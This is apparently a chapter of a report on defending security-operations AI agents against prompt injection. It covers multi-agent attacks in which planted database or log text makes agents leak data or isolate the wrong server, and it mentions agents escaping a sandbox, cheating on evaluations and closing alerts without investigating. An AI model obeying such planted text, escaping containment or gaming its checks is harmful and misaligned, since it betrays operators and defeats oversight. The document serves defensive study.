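A simplified version of CaMeL may not give the same protection as the full design. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style check on command-line instructions left attack success almost unchanged. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the full design with temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. A SOC might use such a rule to require that a computer's memory be copied before any step that would erase it.

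### When one agent instructs another

Agents that are each protected can still be unsafe when connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to search a database of job applicants, one to send messages, and one to coordinate the other two. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator both handled the text as data. But the coordinator put a summary of it into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner trusted requests from the coordinator. The messaging agent added a step to its plan and sent the details to the outsider. Tenet's fake error report exploited similar trust between agents when it passed through Sentry's Seer to a coding agent.

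The researchers solved this by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On their adapted version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with the two channels. The attacks were fixed, so a determined attacker may succeed more often, but all the failures of the separately protected agents had the cause that the new design removes.

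A SOC that uses separate agents for triage and containment needs the same precaution. If the containment agent treats the triage agent's summary as instructions, an attacker who can write to a log may be able to control both agents.

### Permissions, sandboxes and reversible actions

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, but Progent, a program that checks each tool call against a set of rules, can be added to an existing one. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open-weight model, and it reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the researchers say it may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

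Progent did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where 15.4% of attacks succeeded with it and 17.0% without a defence. Those attacks used tools that the task required and changed only a value, such as the size of a refund. Rules about tools can keep a log summariser from isolating machines, but they won't necessarily stop a containment agent from isolating the wrong machine.

IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends read-only access for agents that read logs. Velociraptor's investigator role shows that restricting access helps only in part, since it blocks the takeovers Nakajima demonstrated but does not stop evidence from being hidden. IANS, which advises security teams, also recommends giving each agent its own account. If an agent uses an analyst's account, investigators may be unable to tell its mistakes from the actions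 of an intruder who has the analyst's password.

An agent that needs powerful tools for part of a task can give them up before it reads untrusted text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used proof-checking software to study when a planted instruction can leak data that the task itself would not have revealed. Under the paper's assumptions, the instruction cannot leak such data if, before the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently removes the tools that the instruction could use. If the system removes them later, the agent may already have obeyed the instruction.

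Sandboxes suit jobs that require an agent to run suspicious code, such as the library reviews that Friendly Fire exploited. But every permitted connection is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through the service that supplied their software packages. A sandbox also has to let out the agent's report, which may be false.

Mistakes do less harm when they can be reversed. A person can reconnect a laptop or restore a suspended account in minutes, whereas wiping a disk may destroy the only evidence of how the intruder got in. But an action that is easy to undo can still do lasting harm. If an agent disconnects a hospital's medication system, patients may be harmed in the hour before nurses get it back.

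A SOC can also put a time limit on the agent's actions, for example by having a machine's isolation expire after 30 minutes unless someone confirms it. That limits the harm from a false alarm, but an intruder could wait for the isolation to expire. The system should therefore call a responder well before the limit and leave the machine isolated if the evidence against it is strong.

### Approval gates and hurried people

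Actions that are too dangerous to automate need a person's approval, and the approval should specify the exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves sending a reply, and a planted instruction makes the agent use that approval to send private data instead. Approving only the exact text of the reply prevents this. A SOC should likewise ask for approval to isolate one named laptop, since a general permission to isolate a machine could be used on the payroll server.

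Approval requests and responses should travel over a channel that the intruder can't reach. Intruders at Hugging Face got into its messaging platform, and if approval had been handled there, anyone with a stolen account could have granted it. The approval step should also check that a person is present, since stolen tokens were enough to approve LiteLLM's malicious October release.

One objection to requiring human approval is that people in a hurry will approve almost anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, though they don't measure how often. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice automation bias, and have found it among pilots and doctors. Breitinger and colleagues raise the same concern about forensic examiners. None of this work measures how often SOC analysts approve an agent's unsafe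 requests during an attack, which a designer would need to know.

An agent should not need a reviewer's approval for every action. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in 20, an attacker who can provoke 20 such requests has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent. The extra requests also tire the reviewer. Requiring approval for a few of the most damaging actions should work better than requiring it for many trivial ones.

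Adding a reviewer may also help less than it seems, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation is judging the same forged evidence in a more persuasive form. A forgery that fools each of them 10% of the time would fool both 1% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but probably more often when they rely on the same evidence. The approval screen should show the original record, what the suspect machine is used for, and at least one piece of evidence from a system that machine can't alter. For the most serious decisions, the reviewer could give a verdict before seeing the agent's.

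A SOC can measure its own problem by including bad requests in drills and counting how many people approve.

### What a delay costs

An intruder keeps working during a careful review. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 attacker actions from the busiest day of its break-in, an average of more than five a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute wait would allow about 50 more, though most of the attacking agents' actions failed. The fastest AI run through the Zero Energy network took 5 hours 18 minutes, so a ten-minute wait would be about 3% of that run.

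Responders can therefore often wait a short time for approval, unless the intruder is already copying data or encrypting files. Waiting until Monday is too long, as the weekend break-in at Hugging Face showed, so an approval gate could be worse than none if nobody is on call.

A simple comparison shows when an agent should act without waiting. Let q be the probability that the machine really is compromised, D the cost of delay if it is, and M the cost of isolating it by mistake. Acting at once is better on average when

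qD > (1 − q)M

The agent estimates q from evidence that an attacker may have forged, so a good forgery can raise or lower the estimate. M depends largely on what the machine is for, which is harder for the attacker to change. The SOC should therefore decide before an incident which machines the agent may isolate on its own, as in the example of the power company's office laptops. A medication server should not be on that list, however convincing the evidence seems.

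### Alerts that the agent dismisses

An approval gate doesn't help when a deceived agent classifies malicious activity as harmless, because the agent then proposes no action to approve. People have to look for these mistakes themselves. If they review a random 5% of dismissed alerts, and an intrusion sets off 20 alerts that the agent wrongly dismisses, they have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. This figure assumes that each alert is selected independently, which holds if the SOC selects each one at random, by a method that the attacker can't predict.

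## Government advice and Britain's Cyber Shield plan

Many of these measures now appear in official advice from governments that also want defenders to adopt AI quickly. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. One of the six, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has since announced a plan to defend the whole country with AI agents.

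### Five kinds of risk

The agencies wrote their advice for any organisation that uses AI agents. Most of their examples come from office work, but their five categories of risk apply just as well to a SOC.

Privilege risks come from what an agent has permission to do. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent made every change. In a SOC, responders might let a triage agent isolate machines during one busy incident and forget to withdraw the permission. An intruder who later compromised the agent's tool for looking up suspicious addresses could use the agent to disconnect the backup server.

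Design and configuration risks are weaknesses in how an organisation sets up an agent. One example is checking permissions only when the agent starts. An intruder who had stolen an investigation agent's account could then keep using it after responders cancelled its access, because the agent would still rely on the earlier approval. Weak separation between agents would also let the intruder move from that agent to others.

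Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways their owners didn't intend, with or without an attacker's help. The agencies describe an insider who asks a maintenance agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. During an investigation, cleaning up the logs would destroy evidence. An agent can also take a harmful shortcut to a legitimate goal. If a SOC judged its triage agent by the number of open alerts, the agent might close alerts without investigating them.

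Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. One agent can treat another's mistake as evidence. For example, a triage agent might wrongly link two computers, a forensic agent might build a timeline on that link, and a containment agent might isolate both machines. This can happen without an attack, but an attacker could also trigger it with one false log entry. Agents can also overload a system by handing an unclear task back and forth.

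Accountability risks make it hard to find out afterwards why something happened. If an agent isolates the wrong server, responders need to know whether the intruder forged a record, the agent misread a genuine one, or an analyst gave a careless instruction. Until they know, they can't tell which of the agent's other decisions to trust. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be huge and repetitive, which METR also found when it read 1,300 of them.

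### The recommended controls

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when a job ends. They also want a central register of approved agents, with other systems refusing requests from any agent that isn't on it. They advise organisations to check an agent's authority at every request and keep agents on separate parts of the network, where they can't alter the logs.

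They also recommend separate roles for the agent that coordinates, the agent that reads and the agent that acts. Several agents should agree before one takes a moderately important action, and the most serious actions should also require a person's approval. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent. If an agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask.

Most of this advice suits a SOC, but some of it needs care. The agencies recommend cleaning the text that agents read, which can remove evidence from a security log. Agreement between several agents adds little assurance if they all read the same forged record. The agencies also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. That limits the damage from a hijacked agent, but an intruder could also provoke odd behaviour to get the defenders' agent restricted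 at a moment that suits the intruder. The SOC would then need to be able to contain the intruder by hand.

The agencies say that reliable validation of agents can be "nearly impossible", because test results can change with small differences in wording and current tests only partly reflect real conditions. They therefore advise assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly, and putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

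### Whether containment can be a low-risk task

Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Containing an intruder is neither, because isolating a server can stop a business from working, and the evidence behind the decision may include passwords, personal data and details of what the defenders know. Even the hospital's summariser would read sensitive material. Taken literally, the rule comes close to the AI Now Institute's advice to keep agents out of cyber defence.

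The agencies probably didn't mean it that strictly. They set out approval rules for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took part in any. In their conclusion, they also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and being cautious until security practices, tests and standards mature. This reads more like a starting point than a permanent ban, though a security manager who read only the introduction would think it was a ban.

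Later that month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) offered a more practical test in its guidance on AI for cyber defence. Agents may act on their own if the action is narrow, reversible and approved in advance. By this test, an agent could isolate one of the power company's office laptops. AI could also carry out several written response procedures at once, with people making the high-impact decisions. By August, the Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies had also co-signed the guidance.

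Under the same guidance, response plans should also cover failures and compromises of the AI tools themselves. If responders suspect that someone has poisoned a model, they can return to an earlier version, and they should check that the model behaves as expected before letting it act alone again. A SOC can do this only if it has kept an earlier version and a set of tests to run on it.

### Australia's gradual approach

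On 24 July, three days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about agentic AI. It called agentic AI a potential "powerful force multiplier" for defenders and advised organisations to expand an agent's independence, permissions and range of tasks in stages.

The notice advises organisations to combine three kinds of protection. The first is to isolate agents and strictly control how they interact with other systems. The second is to require approval for risky actions and keep a way to halt an agent partway through a task. The third is assurance, meaning evidence that the agent is safe enough, which comes from monitoring, security assessments and tests by people who try to break it. The notice advises giving an agent more independence only as this evidence improves.

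For containment, a SOC could start by having the agent recommend which machines to isolate, while people decide. If its recommendations were good, the agent could isolate office laptops itself, with a person watching. The SOC could later let it isolate servers too, or never do so. This approach resolves much of the tension in the May guidance, because the SOC judges each action separately and doesn't have to treat all containment as low-risk.

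The notice doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for the next stage. As a rough guide, if an agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. With 30 error-free trials, we can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%. A small SOC may take a long time to collect 300 real containment decisions, so it would have to rely partly on drills.

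A good record is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle an attacker who hasn't tried yet. The agent may be given more independence after handling ordinary malware well, then face an intruder who has spent weeks learning to mislead it. A patient intruder might even wait until the SOC had removed an approval gate. The trials therefore need to include people who know the agent's design and are allowed to adapt their attacks.

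Britain's NCSC gave similar advice in August, after several incidents of agents doing things their owners hadn't authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, to be replaced by formal guidance. According to DIGIT, the NCSC distinguishes between systems where people approve an action beforehand, systems where people watch and can intervene, and systems that run without human review. It also warns against relying solely on written instructions to the agent.

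The NCSC advises deciding in advance who owns an AI agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### Why defenders can't use AI as attackers do

In September, the NCSC published a more sceptical piece, *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. The piece opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that an attacker's problems are all technical and a defender's are all political.

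Chismon says that attackers trying to find out whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection get a clear sign of success, such as the exploit running or the malware contacting its owner (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An AI agent can try something, see that it failed and try again, which is how agents work best.

Defenders often get no clear sign that an action worked. If an agent blocks an address and nothing bad follows, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one. Defenders also act on the systems they are trying to protect, so their mistakes can disrupt the business. Chismon gives the examples of an update that takes down the company's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attacker shutting down the company's IT and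 a defender doing it by mistake.

Much of the security work isn't technical. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) cites NCSC examples such as getting money to replace an old server or finding a suitable time to install an update. An AI agent may write the update in minutes, but it can't make a factory manager agree to stop the production line. The organisation has to balance security against other demands, whereas the attacker can devote the whole operation to getting in.

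Chismon concludes that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, because a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. This argument would hold even if nobody tried to deceive the defenders' agents, and prompt injection strengthens it. It also fits the results of Barnes's simulator, where agents identified the real threat but often contained the wrong things as well.

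The contrast is less sharp for some tasks, however. When an agent repairs a flaw, testers can check that the exploit no longer works and that the program still does its job. These checks show fairly clearly whether the repair succeeded, which helps explain why AI has done well at finding and fixing bugs. Attackers don't get unlimited attempts either, because a failed exploit may set off an alarm. A spy who has spent a year getting into a network could lose that access through an agent's mistake. Chismon's argument is strongest for triage and containment, the tasks in which a SOC would most like to save time.

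Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and gives five criteria for judging whether to automate other tasks. The table applies the NCSC's criteria to two actions, using questions and answers that are only illustrative.

| Criterion | Question | Isolate one office laptop | Block a web domain nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many systems does it affect? | One | Possibly every organisation taking part |
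| Impact | What does a mistake cost? | One person can't work | Any service that uses the domain may fail |
| Criticality | How important are those systems? | Usually not very | Some may belong to hospitals or power companies |
| Predictability | Can defenders foresee the effects? | Mostly | Often not, since services depend on one another in hidden ways |
| Reversibility | Can they undo it? | Within minutes | They can lift the block, but not recover missed payments or appointments |

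The second action is among those that the NCSC itself hopes to automate.

### What Britain has announced

Cyber Shield is a plan to use AI agents to protect government networks and Britain's critical infrastructure. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, outlined the idea in April at the NCSC's annual conference and asked AI companies to work with the government on a "generational endeavour" (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, described a blueprint for it in a lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May, according to SecurityWeek. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the aim was to have it working within five years in sectors including energy, water, health care, transport and finance.

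The NCSC published more detail on 7 July. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in a system, as human testers do when they attack one with its owner's permission, and "blue" agents would defend it. The agents would be federated, meaning each organisation would control its own agents, but the agents could work together. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* adds that the agents could run operations on behalf of the whole country. If one company's agent detected an intruder, for instance, agents elsewhere could learn what to look for and contain the same intruder before it did much damage.

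The NCSC lists six functions the system needs. The table pairs each with something a capable attacker might target. The targets are inferred from attacks on other systems and are not part of the NCSC's plan.

| Planned function | Possible target |
|---|---|
| Reliable AI that can explain itself and safely change live systems | The evidence it reads, and the explanations that persuade people to trust it |
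| Federated agents that cooperate securely | The keys that identify agents, and the accounts that can order national action |
| Automatic discovery and repair of weaknesses | Red agents, which have both access and the skill to attack |
| Sharing of findings between organisations | False or altered messages |
| National scanning for exposed systems | The combined list of the country's weaknesses |
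| Rapid national measures, such as blocking malicious domains | False reports that make the system block a legitimate service |

National scanning already exists in some form, but fully automatic repair doesn't, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC acknowledges that parts of the plan need significant research progress.

### How an attacker might turn it against the country

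The NCSC recognises that it must secure the way agents cooperate. The Five Eyes guidance lists the basic threats to any system of connected agents: attackers may alter messages, resend old ones or impersonate a trusted agent, and one compromised agent may spread false information to the rest. The discussion below infers how these threats apply to Cyber Shield.

Signed messages would stop an outsider from pretending to be a power company's agent, but they wouldn't help if the attacker had deceived the real agent. Suppose an intruder at a small water company plants a log entry that makes the company's agent report a harmless domain as malicious. The agent signs the report with a valid key and sends it to the other agents, which can confirm who sent it but not whether it is true. The least protected member could therefore mislead much better protected ones, so the receiving agents should treat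 a report as evidence to check, not as an order. Peters-Gill and colleagues' separate channels for instructions and data would help here.

A rule for when to act nationally should require different kinds of evidence, such as a record from a network sensor that doesn't depend on text from outsiders, rather than just several organisations reporting the same thing. An attacker can send the same malicious request to many organisations. If 200 received it and it fooled each one's agent 10% of the time, about 20 would send a false report, so a rule that required five reports would almost certainly fail. If every organisation used the same model, the results might be more extreme, with nearly all the agents fooled or nearly none.

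A shared model would make this attack easier to prepare. An attacker who had broken into one member, or obtained the same model, could test attacks on it privately until one worked, then use that attack against every member. A hidden trigger in the model would also affect every member at once. Using several models reduces the danger but costs more, and the models may still share some weaknesses, as Friendly Fire showed with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

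A false report that triggered mass action would do the most damage. A state that wanted to disrupt British hospitals might find it easier to trick Cyber Shield into blocking a company they all rely on than to attack each hospital. It could do this during a real attack, when people expect drastic measures and have little time to check them. Designers could lower the risk by listing services that no agent may block, and by trying each block at a few organisations before extending it. Both measures slow the response slightly, and the list would need protection.

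Other attackers would prefer to keep the system running, because they could learn from it. A spy agency, for example, would gain a great deal from a current list of weaknesses in British infrastructure and from knowing which intruders the defenders had noticed. RAND's two grades for state attackers are the right ones to plan for, because few other targets would justify as much effort.

### The case for speed and the critics' doubts

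The argument for taking these risks is that human defenders may soon be too slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports the NCSC's view that attackers can use AI to do in minutes what once took them weeks. The agency also expects attackers to automate whole intrusions soon. If hundreds of organisations faced such attacks at the same time, there might not be enough responders to approve every defensive step.

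When the plan came out, the NCSC had not yet detected a fully autonomous attack, according to *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026). OpenAI's agents began one two days later, though they had escaped from a test rather than been sent by a criminal. In November, the NCSC used the headline of *Cyber chief* to warn of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in December.

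The Australian Signals Directorate argues that defenders will gain an advantage only if they adopt AI tools at least as quickly as attackers do and can verify and fix what the tools find. It consulted Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, on this advice, and both companies benefit when defenders buy AI. Australia's Department of Home Affairs is less eager. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department told agencies to repair long-neglected basics first and said they don't need the most advanced models to defend themselves well.

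British critics say much the same about Cyber Shield. In Computer Weekly, Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio doubts that organisations with old equipment and slow update schedules can respond at machine speed, or that public bodies can afford to. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks what will happen to the weaknesses that the agents find. Some open-source maintainers have already found that a long list of weaknesses doesn't help if no one has time to work through it.

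A critic quoted by SecurityBrief UK is harsher, noting that nearly a third of government IT is outdated and that half of the vulnerable systems lack a fully funded repair plan. In critical infrastructure, some equipment between the office and industrial networks isn't updated because neither team accepts responsibility for it. An agent can't repair a machine that nobody knows about or decide who should pay for a replacement. These objections are close to Chismon's own point that many defensive problems are political.

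Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argues that organisations are mostly breached through weak passwords, poor login checks and bad settings, rather than the sophisticated attacks that Cyber Shield is meant to stop. The summer's incidents partly support this. Martin reports that models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Jepson's suggestion that AI agents wouldn't flag such problems is less convincing, because the Australian Signals Directorate's May guidance lists insecure settings, excessive permissions and abandoned accounts among the problems AI can help find.

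The critics' objections therefore apply more to automatic repair and national containment than to the plan as a whole. Agents that find forgotten machines and bad settings would help with basic security, and their mistakes would waste some of an administrator's time. Pete Luban of AttackIQ takes a similar middle position, arguing that defenders have to fix old weaknesses but can't wait for AI attacks to mature before they adapt.

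### Where the plan stands

Cyber Shield is still a plan under development. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of its annual review, describes it as a programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response. The July announcement promised to "test, iterate, scale" but set no timetable. The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology have invited universities, infrastructure operators, AI companies and security firms to take part. They intend to start with government and critical sectors and develop commercial versions later. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents that would first identify weaknesses and threats, and only then move towards automatic repair.

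Chismon wrote in September that nobody had yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence. In October, the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book. This chapter may be the promised agenda.

Five years from Keast-Butler's lecture is May 2031, but the NCSC's November warning implies serious attacks on infrastructure by late 2028. Even if the programme meets its original aim, a British power company may face more than two years of such attacks without it. Chismon advises against waiting for agentic defence and recommends continuing to improve security "the traditional way" in the meantime.

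## Standards and laws applied to one AI security product

Suppose a European company sells Gatehouse, an invented SIEM that customers install on their own servers. Gatehouse gathers logs and raises alerts, and its AI agent summarises the alerts and can isolate laptops and servers. Its customers include hospitals and power companies in the European Union, and one US agency. Several documents that a buyer is likely to ask about are voluntary, and some are still drafts. Of the laws, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act affects Gatehouse most directly. The Act applies to almost any product that contains software, and few of its provisions are about AI.

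### The three areas of NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes that a sound security programme achieves, such as containing incidents and keeping tested backups. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, NIST IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), goes through these outcomes and describes what AI changes in three areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. Defend covers using AI in cyber defence and the risks that come with it. Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI.

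Gatehouse falls under Secure because it is an AI system that needs protection, and under Defend because its purpose is cyber defence. The draft gives each outcome a priority in each area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational, which NIST says doesn't mean low). The table shows seven outcomes and what they would require of Gatehouse and its customers.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Application to Gatehouse |
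|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions | 1 | 2 | The agent has only the permissions its job requires, and staff review them regularly |
| Protecting networks from unauthorised access | 2 | 2 | A person or a fixed policy approves network changes that the agent starts |
| Keeping logs | 1 | 1 | Logs record what the agent received and answered, and intruders can't alter them |
| Staying resilient | 2 | 1 | Gatehouse can switch to a trusted version of its model |
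| Having enough capacity | 2 | 2 | The customer reserves computing power for the agent during incidents |
| Understanding the scope of an attack | 3 | 1 | People check the agent's estimate against other evidence |
| Containing incidents | 2 | 3 | Responders can quickly remove a compromised agent's independence and privileges |

The last row shows why a customer shouldn't copy the priorities without thinking. If an intruder tricks Gatehouse into isolating the wrong server, switching off the agent is among the first things to do, yet the draft gives containment its lowest priority under Defend. Megas and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and expect organisations to adjust them.

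The draft's recommendations under Defend and Thwart are also in tension. Under Thwart, it recommends adding automatic blocking and isolation to AI defences because AI attacks move quickly. Under Defend, it recommends a check before an AI tool changes the network. The two are compatible if the check can be a fixed policy, such as a list of machines that the tool may isolate without approval.

Some of the draft's advice would do little against a capable attacker. It suggests confidence thresholds to show whether an AI output is reliable enough to act on, but a good forgery would make the model more confident. Its advice that customers preserve the agent's inputs, outputs and chain of decisions is more useful, because investigators would need these records to work out whether someone had deceived the agent.

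The Profile doesn't specify how capable an attacker the defenses should stop or what counts as passing. Two hospitals could both report that they limit their agents' permissions, even if one has blocked its agent from critical servers and the other has only removed a few unused accounts. RAND's security levels are at least defined by the attacker each level should stop.

The Profile is voluntary, and so is the underlying framework for companies, though a 2017 executive order required US federal agencies to use the framework. Agencies may draw on the draft Profile before NIST finishes it, so the US customer could make some of these outcomes binding by writing them into its contract with Gatehouse's maker.

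### Which draft is current

The draft dates from 16 December 2025, and NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to follow with an initial public draft in 2026. For an online session in April, NIST (2026) circulated proposed changes on two topics that commenters had raised, and it held two more sessions in May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, summarizes feedback from a January workshop that was also meant to inform the next draft. The themes included the need for consistent terms, guidance based on specific risks, and worked examples.

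In mid-November, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft, so the December 2025 text remains current. The page's new title doesn't indicate a new edition, since NIST now often writes SI, for "super intelligence", where it used to write AI.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists a public draft, a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final Profile. A contract that refers to the Profile should therefore give the date of the version, or the seller and the agency may later disagree about what the seller promised.

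### Overlays for different parts of the same product

The Profile describes results, so an agency still has to choose the measures that produce them. US law requires civilian agencies to select security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes a series of overlays that would adapt those controls to AI. An overlay is more specific than the Profile because it sets out the controls in full, with guidance on using them.

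In January, NIST (2026) listed five planned volumes:

1. an overview and the method
2. predictive AI
3. generative AI
4. controls for AI developers
5. AI agents, both single and in groups

Gatehouse would need most of these overlays because it uses predictive AI to spot unusual logins, generative AI to write summaries, and an agent to isolate machines. Its maker may also count as a developer. Someone at the agency would have to combine the overlays and resolve any conflicts between them.

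The plan was to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The volume on agents is last in the planned order, so the overlay for the part of Gatehouse that can do the most damage may be published last.

Until then, the agency has to adapt the general controls itself. Some fit well, such as those on least privilege and protecting audit records. The control on checking inputs is harder to apply because Gatehouse has to keep malformed input as evidence, whereas a payroll program can reject it. The agency could interpret the control as requiring Gatehouse to label text from outsiders and keep it out of the agent's instructions.

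The overlays would bind Gatehouse's maker only indirectly. The agency has the legal duty to secure its systems, and a seller that can't support the chosen controls risks losing the sale.

### ETSI's European baseline

The European standards body ETSI publishes EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements specifically for AI models and systems. It was developed from a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The standard is voluntary, but customers can require it in a contract.

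The standard separates the duties of the developer, who builds the AI system, from those of the operator, who runs it. The developer has to test the system before release, and the operator has to test it again before putting it to use. This is useful for Gatehouse because its maker and a hospital might otherwise each assume that the other had tested the agent. The standard recommends independent testers but doesn't require them.

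Developers must also design the system to withstand hostile and unexpected inputs. They must assess the risk before giving it access to other systems, and limit that access to what its function requires. They must publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they release, which would reveal a swapped file but not poisoned training data.

EN 304 223 lets each organisation decide, in its own threat model, which attackers to plan for. If Gatehouse's maker planned only for amateurs, the product could have orderly documents and pass the maker's own tests, but still fail against a criminal group that had bought a copy to practise on. A power company should therefore ask to see the threat model before accepting a claim that Gatehouse meets the standard.

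### One poisoned log entry in two catalogues

A threat model needs a list of possible attacks, and two public catalogues provide one. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which describes techniques attackers use against AI systems and steps defenders can take. OWASP, an international community of software security specialists, publishes a top ten of risks for agentic applications. Neither catalogue is legally binding. The Cyber AI Profile refers readers to ATLAS and to other OWASP material for many of its outcomes.

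In this example, an outsider sends a request to a hospital's website with a user-agent header written to resemble a message from the SOC manager. In the header, the outsider tells the AI agent that the backup server is infected and that the request itself was an authorised test. Gatehouse logs the request, and the agent reads it. The table maps the events that follow to both catalogues.

| Step | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP's agentic list |
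|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | Indirect prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| The agent isolates the backup server | AI agent tool invocation | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| The agent labels the attacker's request harmless | Evasion of an AI model | Agent goal hijack |
| An analyst trusts the summary and closes the case | External harm | Human-agent trust exploitation |

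The mapping involves some judgement, and another analyst might choose differently for the last two rows. ATLAS is more helpful for reconstructing the attack because it treats each technique as a step towards the attacker's goal. Investigators can also use its technique names to compare the incident with others. OWASP's list is more helpful to Gatehouse's designers because its categories describe weaknesses they can fix. It also has an entry for the analyst's misplaced trust, which programmers might otherwise leave out of the threat model.

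*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from NIST, is a third catalogue. It classifies attacks by when in the system's life they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The details about the attacker are particularly useful to Gatehouse's maker, because an outsider who can only send web requests and an intruder who has read the agent's instructions need separate tests. NIST (2026) announced the draft on 9 November, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

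OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 weaknesses from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, ATLAS and the EU's AI Act. This could save Gatehouse's maker from rewriting the same answer for each customer. But the crosswalk only shows which controls are relevant to which weaknesses, so the maker still has to find out whether its own versions of those controls work.

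### What a test adds to a catalogue

A seller could truthfully claim that Gatehouse covers all ten OWASP risks if it has a countermeasure for each, but a buyer might learn almost nothing from this about how often an attack would succeed. For example, the countermeasure for goal hijacking could be a filter that an adaptive attacker gets past nine times out of ten.

Suppose the seller then tries ten attacks for each risk, and all 100 fail. With no successes in ten independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate for that kind of attack is below about 26%. An attacker needs just one kind to work, so the 100 failures are weaker evidence of security than the total suggests.

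A test of resistance to attack has to specify the attacker and what counts as a successful attack. For Gatehouse, the attacker might be an outsider who can write to the logs, owns a copy of the product and has several weeks to improve the attack. The testers would count wrongly isolated machines and hidden intrusions separately. They would also measure how well Gatehouse handled ordinary alerts, because an agent could avoid isolating the wrong server by never isolating anything.

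CAISI, the US centre that tested DeepSeek's models, has done such testing. NIST reports that the centre found security flaws in products from three leading American AI companies and built complete attacks to learn how hard the flaws were to exploit. One attack could have compromised ChatGPT's agent mode. A catalogue could have suggested where to look, but it took completed attacks to show that someone could exploit the flaws. The companies fixed all of them.

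CAISI has also found agents using their tools to cheat on evaluations. Gatehouse's testers should therefore check the machines directly rather than rely on the agent's report that it left a server connected.

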